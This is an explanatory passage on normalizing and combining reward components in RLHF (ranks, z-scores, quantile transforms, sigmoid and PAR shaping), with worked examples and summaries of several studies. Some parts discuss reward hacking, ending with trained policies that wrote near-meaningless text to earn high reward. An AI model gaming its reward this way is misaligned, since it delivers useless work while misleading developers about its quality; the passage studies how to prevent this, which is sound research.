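Adding ranks across components is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Here the components are the voters and the responses are the candidates. The result depends on which responses are in the group, so adding a third response can reverse the order of two others, as can also happen when the voters are annotators with conflicting values.

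Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and safety a weight of 0.6. Response X scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and Y scores 0.6 and 0.8.

- If the group contains only X and Y, X wins on helpfulness and gets 0.4 points, while Y wins on safety and gets 0.6. Y comes first.
- Now add Z, with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. X beats both others on helpfulness and Z on safety, for 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. Y beats both others on safety, for 1.2 points. X comes first.

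The scores of X and Y haven't changed. Z lies between them on helpfulness, which doubles X's lead in helpfulness rank, but it doesn't lie between them on safety. The weighted sum of raw scores puts Y ahead, by 0.72 to 0.70, with or without Z. Standardizing each component separately can also produce such reversals, because Z changes the standard deviations, but Y stays ahead in this example.

The three-way tie between C, E and G in the group of eight is just as fragile. If F were removed, C and E would rank ahead of G. If A were removed instead, G and E would rank ahead of C. Both are below-average responses that the policy happened to sample. In another group for the same prompt, the other responses could be different, and the advantages of C and G could be in a different order.

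Larger groups reduce this randomness. As the group grows, a response's evenly spaced score approaches the probability that a new response from the current policy would be worse than it, minus the probability that the new response would be better. Two responses therefore get scores that are far apart if the policy often produces responses that rank between them, regardless of the difference in their raw scores.

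### What a rank update optimizes

Rank updates never change the average rank reward. In every pair, one response's win is the other's loss, so the rewards R sum to zero in every group. Win rates also have a fixed sum. If a response's win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats, with ties counting half, the win rates in a group of eight always add up to four. A plot of the average rank reward would stay flat at zero while the model improved, so developers have to track the raw scores instead.

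Yet the update is not zero, because it makes higher-ranked responses more likely and lower-ranked ones less likely. When one response becomes more likely to be good, the ranks of the others fall. The true gradient of the group's total reward would include this loss, which exactly cancels the gain. The update omits the loss because it treats the other responses as fixed. It therefore follows the gradient of a different quantity, the margin by which a slightly changed policy would outrank the current one. After each step, the changed policy becomes the new basis for comparison.

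Beating the previous policy at every step is not the same as climbing towards a fixed goal, as a case with three outcomes shows. Let a response fail, succeed partly or succeed fully. Let p be the probability of at least partial success and q the probability of full success. Averaged over possible groups, the rank update for one prompt is

(1 − q)∇p + p∇q

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If this were the gradient of some fixed function of p and q, the derivative of the first coefficient with respect to q would have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to p. They are −1 and +1, so no such function exists. The value of raising one probability depends on the other in a way that no single objective can reproduce, and the update can even favour an option with a lower mean score. With only two outcomes the expression reduces to ∇p, and a rank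 update simply raises the pass rate.

The threshold method has a clearer goal. Patel and colleagues argue that it keeps a well-defined objective where plain GRPO on ratings with several levels does not. With large groups and equal weights, threshold k contributes ∇pₖ/√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √pₖ. For each prompt the update thus increases the sum of these terms over all thresholds. (In their experiments the researchers also normalized the advantages across the batch afterwards.)

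When a reward combines the ranks of several components, the trade-off between those components shifts as the policy changes. Once the policy's responses are all about equally safe, with scores between 0.97 and 0.99, their safety ranks still run from +1 to −1. A difference of 0.01 in safety can then offset a large difference in helpfulness, even though the developer never changed the weights.

### Ranks against z-scores on a single reward

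Choi and colleagues made the most extensive comparison. They argue for GOPO on the grounds that reward models are more reliable about the order of rewards than about their size. They compared GOPO with GRPO, which uses z-scores, by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The main tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering chat requests. Each task used a single reward from a learned reward model, so the experiments did not test the balance between components.

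GOPO's average raw reward was higher throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. Higher reward doesn't prove that the responses were better, because the policy might be exploiting the reward model. GPT-5 therefore compared responses from the two policies at the same training step on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most criteria won the comparison. The table summarizes GOPO's win rates over all reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, including those in the paper's appendix.

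| Model | Task | Average win rate | Lowest to highest | Average at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summarization | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.52 |
| 4B | Summarization | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.54 |
| 8B | Summarization | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.56 |
| 8B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.57 |

GOPO outperforms GRPO on average in every setting, though only slightly on chat, and GRPO does better at several individual checkpoints. More strikingly, GOPO matched GRPO's final held-out reward in about half the training steps, for example after 100 of 200 steps for the 8B model on summarization. At those checkpoints, the judge preferred GOPO's responses to the fully trained GRPO policy's in 50% to 53% of cases. On a third task, following instructions that a program can partly check, the 1.7B model also reached higher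 scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

Part of this speed may come from larger updates. The ranks 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and neighbouring GOPO advantages are 4/(G − 1) apart, so their mean square is

[4/(G − 1)]² · (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

GRPO's advantages are z-scores, so their mean square is exactly 1. Choi and colleagues prove that the squared random noise in an update is proportional to the mean square of the advantages if the responses contribute uncorrelated noise of equal variance. Under that condition, the formula for the mean square of GOPO's advantages also gives the ratio of GOPO's squared noise to GRPO's. With eight responses the ratio is 36/21, or 1.71, so GOPO's advantages are 1.31 times as large as GRPO's in the root-mean-square sense. In very large groups the squared-noise ratio falls to 1.33.

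The experiments don't control for this difference. They used the same learning rate for both methods and compared them after equal numbers of steps. GOPO's KL divergence from the reference policy rose more steeply, and the paper links both this rise and GOPO's faster convergence to the larger gradients. A fairer test would compare the two policies at equal KL divergence, or divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31 so that they range from +1.53 to −1.53.

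The effect of the factor of 1.31 depends on the optimizer. Adam-type optimizers divide each gradient by its recent size, which largely removes a constant factor. But this factor applies only to the reward part of the objective, not the KL penalty, so it works like a 24% cut in the penalty's coefficient β.

The win rates also leave it unclear whether GOPO reaches higher quality than the other method or the same quality sooner. For the 4B model on summarization, GOPO's average win rate was 0.55 in the first half of training and 0.50 over the last three checkpoints, as one would expect if both methods were approaching the same quality at different speeds. On chat, however, the 4B and 8B models had slightly higher win rates in the second half than in the first, which is harder to explain by a difference in speed.

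Ranks clearly underperformed in an experiment in *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a study of joke writing. A language model compared pairs of jokes to rate 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Ajayi and Mitra then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these jokes, without sampling new ones, weighting each joke in proportion to exp(A), where A is its advantage. The experiment again used a single reward, and its procedure differs from online reinforcement learning.

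The z-scores of the ratings were skewed, with a median of −0.479, so the researchers tried two alternatives. Winsorizing (here, clipping the two highest ratings before standardization) left the median unchanged, and their leaderboard includes no model trained with it. Ranks from −1 to +1 brought the median to zero, but the resulting model was less funny, scoring 955 on an Elo-type scale across 50 news headlines, against 1,094 for the model trained with z-scores. On the usual Elo scale, the z-score model would win about 69% of comparisons. In a second pair of models, which write out their reasoning before the joke, the scores were 950 and 957, a difference well within the margin of error.

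Ajayi and Mitra conclude that forced symmetry penalizes good jokes and discards useful information about size. Their loss doesn't penalize any joke, because every weight is positive. A simpler explanation is that ranking also shrank the advantages, whose standard deviation fell from 1.000 to 0.602. This made the weights more alike, so the best joke in a group counted at most 7.4 times as much as the worst. The GOPO experiments had the opposite problem, since ranking came with larger advantages, but in both cases the method with the more spread-out advantages performed better.

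The source of the scores could also matter. A joke's rating summarized many direct comparisons with the other jokes for the same prompt, while a reward model estimates each score from the text alone. The joke ratings probably measured the sizes of the differences more accurately, so discarding those sizes would do more harm in the joke experiment.

### Ranking one component beside another

The most direct evidence on combining components comes from Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*. Their main reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with a further 0.2 for correct format. They add a score for whether the model's written reasoning influences its answer. To compute it, they shuffle the reasoning steps and measure how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens drops under a frozen copy of the original model. A large drop suggests that the answer depends on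 the order of the steps.

The size of this drop varies from question to question, so the method ranks the correct responses in each group by their drop. The response with the smallest drop gets −λ, the one with the largest gets +λ, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. A response gets 0 from this component if it is incorrect or is the only correct one in its group.

Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two kinds of puzzle, with eight responses per question, and tested it on five kinds it had not seen in training. The table gives the average accuracy across five difficulty levels. For the last two rows, they measured the same property by cutting the reasoning short at several points instead of shuffling it.

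| Added component | Weight λ | Form | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 1.0 | Raw | 34.5 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 1.0 | Ranked | 39.8 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 0.3 | Ranked | 41.3 |
| Shortened reasoning | 1.0 | Raw | 30.2 |
| Shortened reasoning | 1.0 | Ranked | 34.0 |

At the same weight, the component lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when raw and raised it by 1.8 points when ranked. The ranked version beat the raw one at all five levels of difficulty. If each level had 500 test problems, as the default level did, the sampling error of each average is about one percentage point. The 5.3-point difference between raw and ranked is much larger than that error, but the 1.8-point gain over no added component could be due to chance. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs.

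Ranking the other measure improved accuracy by 3.8 points over the raw version, but accuracy was still 4.0 points lower than without the component. A comparable scale lets a component influence the update in proportion to its weight, which helps only if the component rewards something useful. The model trained on the raw version of this measure learned to write very short reasoning, averaging 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the model trained without it.

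The experiment also does not show whether the raw shuffling score needed ranking or just a smaller weight, because the researchers tried it only at a weight of 1.0. Besides changing the scale, ranking centres the component among the correct responses, so that it no longer shifts their average reward relative to that of the incorrect ones. Subtracting the mean and dividing by a suitable constant might have achieved much of the same effect, but no run tested this.

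A weight of 0.3 may have worked better than 1.0 because it keeps the reward for every correct response well above the reward for any incorrect one. With a weight of 0.3, the lowest-ranked correct response gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a weight of 1.0, it gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an incorrect response with the same format.

Unlike the sum of two rank transforms in the shared batch, this design keeps the correctness reward in its real units and turns only the added score into a rank. To apply it to the eight responses, we could set a minimum safety score, say 0.5, give 1 to every response that meets it, and add a helpfulness rank among those responses, weighted by 0.3. G would then come first with 1.3, A would be the lowest of the safe responses with 0.7, and H would come last with 0. This only works if the safety threshold means the same thing on every prompt.

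## Quantiles measured against a reference policy

Ranks within a group shift as the policy changes, whereas the quantile transform compares each score with a fixed distribution. For each prompt, the developer samples responses from the reference policy and scores them on the component. The transformed score of a response y is the share of reference responses that score no higher:

q(y) = Pr(r(y′) ≤ r(y)), where y′ is a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt

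The quantile q is F evaluated at the response's raw score, where F is the component's cumulative distribution function under the reference policy. A safety quantile of 0.8 means that the response is at least as safe as 80% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

Each prompt has its own F, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores on one prompt doesn't change the quantiles. This removes the arbitrary offsets of Bradley–Terry scores, but it also removes information about the absolute level of the reward. If the reference policy answers a prompt unsafely nine times out of ten, a response can reach a safety quantile of 0.85 and still be unsafe.

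### Uniform scores and win rates

If a component's scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this result the probability integral transform. For any level α between 0 and 1,

Pr(q ≤ α) = Pr(F(r) ≤ α) = Pr(r ≤ F⁻¹(α)) = F(F⁻¹(α)) = α

The second step requires F to be strictly increasing, so that it has an inverse. Every component starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 on every prompt, whatever the shape of its raw distribution.

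A response's quantile is also its win rate, the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy. The average quantile over the policy's responses is therefore the policy's win rate against the reference policy. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds on this identity. A policy that maximizes the expected quantile minus the KL penalty also maximizes its win rate minus that penalty. The average quantile starts at 0.5 and rises as the policy improves, so it can be used to track progress, unlike the average within-group rank.

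Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, count it as a full win, as in the definition above. The choice matters for a pass-or-fail component. If the reference policy passes with probability p, a pass always scores 0.5 more than a fail when ties count as half a win, but only p more when they count as a full win. On a hard prompt with p = 0.05, counting ties as full wins therefore leaves the component with almost no effect on the summed reward.

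### The eight responses against ten reference responses

Suppose the reference policy's ten responses to the shared prompt score 0.1, 0.2, … 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.50, 0.55, … 0.95 on safety. Counting ties as full wins gives these quantiles:

| Response | Helpfulness quantile | Safety quantile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
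| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| H | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

H comes last and gets a clearly negative advantage, whereas evenly spaced ranks left it exactly average. C, E and G no longer tie, and their order doesn't depend on which other responses are in the group, although a different set of ten reference responses could change it.

F, G and H all have a helpfulness quantile of 1.0. This limits the effect of H's mistaken score of 9.0, which counts no more than a score of 1.0 would. But it also means that G, which is more helpful than all ten reference responses, gets no more credit than F, which only equals the best of them. The transform therefore saturates where the policy is improving. Counting ties as half wins would lower F to 0.95 but leave G and H equal. Averaging a sigmoid of the score differences, instead of counting wins, would keep G and H slightly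 apart. The safety quantiles saturate at the low end, where H's score of 0.10 counts the same as 0.49.

Percentile-anchored rescaling sounds similar but works differently. It divides a score by the gap between two percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th or the 20th and 80th, usually after subtracting a centre or the lower percentile:

(r − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

For the same ten helpfulness scores, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.145 and 0.955 by linear interpolation. With these as anchors, G becomes 1.4 and H becomes 10.9. With the 20th and 80th percentiles, G becomes 1.9 and H becomes 16.1. Like scaling by the median, this transform is linear, so an outlier's value can still grow without limit. Clipping at the anchors would stop that growth, but scores between them would still be scaled linearly, so their distribution would not become uniform.

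*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) applies "quantile normalization" to the feedback for a router that chooses which reward model judges each pair of responses, not to the components of a policy's reward.

### Transforming the quantile again

Balashankar and colleagues call q the calibrated reward, though "calibrated" here does not mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Their method estimates q from 100 reference responses per prompt, applies an increasing function Φ to the estimate, and trains the policy on the result with PPO.

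The choice of Φ depends on how people will use the model. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Worst-of-N represents an attacker who tries N times and keeps the least safe response. Because q is uniform under the reference policy, the optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and N, and not on the reward model or the reference policy. Choices of Φ can therefore be compared numerically before training any language model.

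For ordinary use, the best choice is Φ(q) = q, and log q is almost as good. For best-of-4, e^(10q) came close to the numerically optimized function, and for worst-of-4, −e^(−10q) performed well. The slope of e^(10q) is 148 times as steep at q = 1 as at q = 0.5, so it gives most weight to differences among the best responses, which best-of-4 delivers. The slope of −e^(−10q) is 148 times as steep at q = 0 as at q = 0.5, which gives most weight to differences among the worst responses.

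With β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the second function makes a response at the reference policy's 10th percentile about 1,000 times less likely, but makes the best response only 1.6 times more likely. This function could suit a safety component, where avoiding the worst responses matters more than perfecting the good ones.

The experiments used Google's PaLM-2 S as the policy and three tasks: helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines were PPO on the raw scores and three methods designed for high win rates (IPO, BonBon and BOND). A larger reward model evaluated the responses, and it matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs.

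With Φ(q) = q, the method had higher win rates than the baselines at the same KL divergence on both dialogue tasks, and matched the best of them on summaries. With the exponential functions, it improved on the best baseline by up to 3% in best-of-4 helpfulness, 8% in best-of-4 summaries and 5% in worst-of-4 harmlessness. The comparison with PPO on raw scores is the most informative about the transform, because both use the same training algorithm.

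Balashankar and colleagues trained separate reward models and separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a single reward in each run, so they did not test the balance between components.

They also report that calibration reduces reward hacking. To test this, they added a fixed phrase to the preferred responses in the training data and then to the rejected responses in a test set. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. The quantile transform alone cannot have caused this, because it never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The improvement probably comes from how they trained the calibrated models.

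### A known normalizing constant

Matrenok and colleagues use uniformity for a different purpose. The formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), gives the probabilities only up to a normalizing constant Z, which makes them add up to 1. With Z included, the formula in logarithms is

β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β ln Z

If Z were known, a developer could train the policy by regression on individual stored responses, without generating new ones during training.

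The obstacle is that Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and a few very high scores can dominate this average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. With quantiles, Z is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1 this is about 2,203 for every prompt. The method, QRPO, trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides of the logarithmic equation, with q in place of r.

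The same formula limits how much the optimal policy can favour any response. The largest possible quantile is 1, so at β = 0.1 no response's probability density can rise by more than a factor of e¹⁰/2,203, or about 10. The limit is close to 1/β when β is small. If the reference policy exploits a loophole like H's once in 1,000 responses, the optimal policy exploits it at most about once in 100. With raw helpfulness scores, H's lead of 7.7 over G would multiply the ratio of H's probability to G's by e⁷⁷, or about 10³³.

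The constant also determines which responses become more likely. The right-hand side of the regression is positive only if q exceeds β ln Z. At β = 0.1, β ln Z is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses have a target probability above their current one. At β = 0.001, only the top 1% do.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. DPO and SimPO use only which response is better, while REBEL uses the difference between their raw scores. They trained 225 models per method, varying the data and hyperparameters, and selected the best ones on a validation set. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, in percent, on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on Magpie-Air or UltraFeedback.

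| Starting model | Training data | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads by 1.4 and 2.8 points with Llama but barely leads with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, it passes an average of 32.7% of tests, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 20.9% before training.

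These results are weak evidence about the quantile transform itself, because no reported comparison kept the training method fixed and replaced quantiles with raw scores. The chat runs also used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With a single reference response, q is either 0 or 1, so the reward shows only whether a response matched or beat that reference.

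The results also do not test the tenfold limit. The chat runs used β from 0.0003 to 0.003, which puts the limit between 333 and 3,333. All runs used a single scalar reward, so they did not test the balance between components. ArmoRM, the reward model for chat, combines several objectives internally, but QRPO transforms only its final score.

### How many reference responses are enough

When a response's quantile q is estimated from K reference responses, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/K). At the median this is 0.16 for K = 10 and 0.05 for K = 100. With 95% probability, the largest error across all responses to a prompt is below 0.43 for K = 10 and below 0.14 for K = 100. Getting it below 0.05 takes about 740 reference responses.

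These errors can't reverse the order of responses within a component, because every response to the prompt is compared with the same reference scores. But they can create ties and stretch or shrink the gaps between quantiles. When a developer sums the components, the changed gaps can reverse the order of the totals.

Saturation is the more persistent problem. The estimated quantile is exactly 1.0 when a response matches or beats all K reference responses, which happens with probability q^K for a response whose true quantile is q. At the 95th percentile, this probability is 60% with K = 10 and 0.6% with K = 100. At the 99th percentile, it is still 37% with K = 100. As the policy improves, more of its responses reach these high quantiles. Under the optimal policy for β = 0.1, the estimate would be exactly 1.0 for 49% of responses with K = 10 and for 9% with K = 100.

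Matrenok and colleagues measured how the number of reference responses affects training. When the training responses came from the reference policy itself, adding more reference responses steadily improved the result. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, and more helped little. The stronger model's responses mostly score in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where additional reference responses rarely help to tell them apart.

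Generating the reference responses takes computing time, but the developer needs to do it only once per prompt. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that generating 100 responses per prompt took about 29% of their total training time. They count one unit of computation for each reference response and three for each training pass, two of them for backpropagation. They trained for the equivalent of 80 passes over the data, so the share is 100/(100 + 240). With a single pass, it would be 100/103, or 97%.

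Under the same assumptions, using one reference response and a single pass reduces the share to 25%. Several components can use the same set of reference responses, so each extra component adds only the work of scoring them.

### Refreshing the reference

More samples can't help once the policy writes responses that the reference policy practically never produces. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles then become less informative and suggest training in rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference. Updating the reference spreads out the top of the scale again. After one round that reaches the optimum at β = 0.1, a response at the old 90th percentile falls to the 37th percentile of the new reference, and one at the old 99th falls to the 90th.

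Refreshing also raises the limit on how far the policy can move. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/N, provided the reward stays the same. Two rounds at β = 0.1 with the original quantiles can thus multiply a response's probability density by up to about 20. If the developer recalculates the quantiles for the second round, each round can multiply it by about 10, which raises the limit to about 100. A response like H can get both increases if it still has the highest score in the second round.

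Refreshing the reference policy often also makes the trade-offs between reward components shift, as they do with within-group ranks. If the developer replaced the reference at every step, the quantiles would effectively be ranks in a very large group sampled from the current policy.

### Adding several quantile scores

With a fixed reference policy, the trade-off between raw helpfulness and raw safety scores stays the same throughout training but differs between prompts. At equal weights, a gain of 10 percentage points in the helpfulness quantile always offsets a loss of 10 points in the safety quantile, but the change in raw safety this represents depends on the prompt. A drop of 0.01 in raw safety lowers the safety quantile by 50 percentage points if the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0.97 and 0.99, but by only one point if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

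Each component's influence also changes as it improves. The helpfulness and safety quantiles both start with a standard deviation of 0.29. Once training has spread all helpfulness quantiles evenly between 0.9 and 1.0, their standard deviation is only 0.03. If the safety quantiles still cover their full range, their standard deviation is now ten times as large. This shift makes sense if helpfulness is already good enough, but not if the differences near the top matter most. When every response in a group has a helpfulness quantile of 1.0, helpfulness has no influence on that group's GRPO update.

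The sum of uniform scores is not generally uniform. Let S = (q₁ + q₂)/2 be the mean of two quantiles. Its distribution depends on how the components vary together under the reference policy, and so does the normalizing constant. At β = 0.1, three simple cases give:

| Components under the reference policy | Distribution of S | Z | Largest possible rise in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always have equal quantiles | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2,203 | 10 times |
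| Independent | Triangular, with its peak at 0.5 | 869 | 25 times |
| Exactly opposed, q₂ = 1 − q₁ | Always 0.5 | 148 | None |

With independent components and weights wₖ, the constant is a product of one factor per component:

Z = Πₖ (β/wₖ)(exp(wₖ/β) − 1)

This closed form requires helpfulness and safety to be independent. In practice they may well be related, and their separate quantiles don't show how. If they are related, the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt.

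The wrong constant can considerably distort a regression method such as QRPO. If the components are independent but the developer uses the single-component value of 2,203, the target probabilities add up to 39%. Then 11% of the reference policy's responses have targets above their current probability, compared with 21% with the correct constant. PPO and GRPO don't use this constant, so the error doesn't affect them.

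A second quantile transform solves the problem without assuming independence. The developer calculates S for each reference response, then replaces the S of a training response with the share of reference values at or below it. If S is continuous, the result is again uniform under the reference policy, so the original constant applies. The reference responses already have scores on every component, so this step needs no further samples. It preserves the order of the sums, including the trade-off set by the weights, but discards how far apart the sums are.

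## Sigmoid and other bounded curves

A quantile transform takes the shape of its curve from reference responses. A squashing function has a fixed formula instead, with a floor and a ceiling that no score can pass. The two most common are the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), with slope 1 − tanh²(x)

The sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Both are steepest at x = 0, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 and tanh's is 1, and flatten towards the ends. Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, so replacing a sigmoid with tanh doubles the component's range and halves the width of its steep part. The constant −1 cancels in GRPO.

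### Centre and steepness

To apply a sigmoid to a reward component, the developer chooses a centre c and a steepness k:

f(r) = σ(k(r − c))

The centre is the raw score that maps to 0.5, and the slope there is k/4. At a distance of 3.6/k from the centre, the slope is a tenth of that and the curve is nearly saturated.

The median helpfulness score of the eight responses, 0.8, is a natural centre for the sigmoid. The table shows the sigmoid of helpfulness, with k = 1, plus the raw safety score, first for this centre and then for a centre of 5.

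| Response | Helpfulness, centre 0.8 | Sum with safety | Helpfulness, centre 5 | Sum with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| E | 0.52 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| F | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| G | 0.62 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| H | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

With the centre at 0.8, H drops from first place in the plain sum to last, scoring 1.10 to C's 1.38. The standard deviation of helpfulness is now 0.19, close to safety's 0.25. No error in H's helpfulness score could lift H above C. C gets 0.43 for helpfulness, so H can lead by at most 0.57 there, which is less than C's 0.85 lead in safety.

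With the centre at 5, H comes first again. The seven ordinary responses lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where their transformed helpfulness scores differ by at most 0.016, while H lies on the upper part. A centre of −5 would put all eight on the flat upper part, between 0.994 and 1, and safety alone would determine the order. Centring the curve too high or too low is an easy mistake with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the level of its scores is arbitrary.

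A poorly chosen steepness causes similar problems. With k = 10 and the centre back at 0.8, the curve is almost a pass/fail threshold. D gets 0.27 and E gets 0.73, although their raw scores are only 0.2 apart, and H ranks fourth by summed score. With k = 0.1, the helpfulness scores of A to G span 0.03, so safety determines their order. Steepness therefore acts as a hidden weight, since near the centre the effective weight of helpfulness is k/4 times its nominal weight.

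### Preference as Reward

The score of a reference response can supply a separate centre for each prompt. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use this idea in a method called Preference as Reward (PAR):

R = (1/M) Σₘ σ(r − r_ref,m)

Here r is the raw score of the policy's response, and r_ref,m is the score of the m-th of M reference responses to the same prompt. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels in the difference r − r_ref,m. Training starts from the reference policy, so the differences are initially near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

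Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that a person prefers the policy's response to the reference response. The PAR reward averages this probability over the reference responses, so it estimates a win rate against the reference policy, as a quantile does by counting wins. With the ten reference responses that gave F and G equal helpfulness quantiles, PAR gives F 0.61 and G 0.68.

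PAR fixes the steepness at 1, which is right only if the differences between scores are well-calibrated log-odds. Doubling a reward model's scores makes the curve twice as steep, even though the order of the responses stays the same.

The theoretical argument for PAR concerns the critic in PPO. The critic learns to predict the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the current token to the end of the response, by minimizing squared error. Very large rewards can cause very large errors. An inaccurate critic then produces unreliable advantages, which cause erratic policy updates.

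Fu and colleagues prove that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The proof has two steps:

1. The return can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size.
2. A quantity that stays within an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, and here w is 2/(1 − γ).

This bound is very loose, since it equals one million at the γ of 0.999 used in the experiments. The timing of the rewards gives a tighter limit. The PAR reward arrives once, at the last token, and every other token carries only a KL penalty. Without that penalty, the return would lie between 0 and 1, so its variance could not exceed 0.25. The KL terms have no fixed limit, so the theorem requires their coefficient to be small enough. The same reasoning applies to any reward with a fixed range, so it is a reason to bound the reward but not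 to choose a sigmoid over other bounded curves.

### PAR against seven other methods

Fu and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Each run optimized a single learned reward, so the comparison tests resistance to reward hacking rather than the balance between several components. The basic reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly, which left the policy plenty of errors to exploit.

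Four of the alternatives transform the score:

- standardization with a running mean and standard deviation;
- clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean;
- min-max scaling, (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), with the running minimum and maximum;
- a log-sigmoid, which flattens for high scores but keeps falling for low ones.

Three other methods change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, ODIN separates response length from quality, and Reg adds a regularization term to reward-model training.

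After each policy was trained, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the model before PPO, using a statistical correction to remove the effect of answer length. DeepSeek-V3 also graded two-turn conversations from MT-Bench from 0 to 10.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | MT-Bench, overall |
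|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0 | 899 | 5.15 | 3.98 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1 | 2,008 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| Standardization | 0.0 | 3,183 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 1,159 | 5.75 | 4.01 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 5.54 | 4.10 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.81 | 4.31 | 5.06 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 1,073 | 5.53 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
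| ODIN | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.45 |

PAR has the best score on both benchmarks. Five methods end near zero because their policies learned to write nearly meaningless text that earns high reward. A policy trained on the unshaped reward wrote a string of technical and cosmic terms with no usable content when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace.

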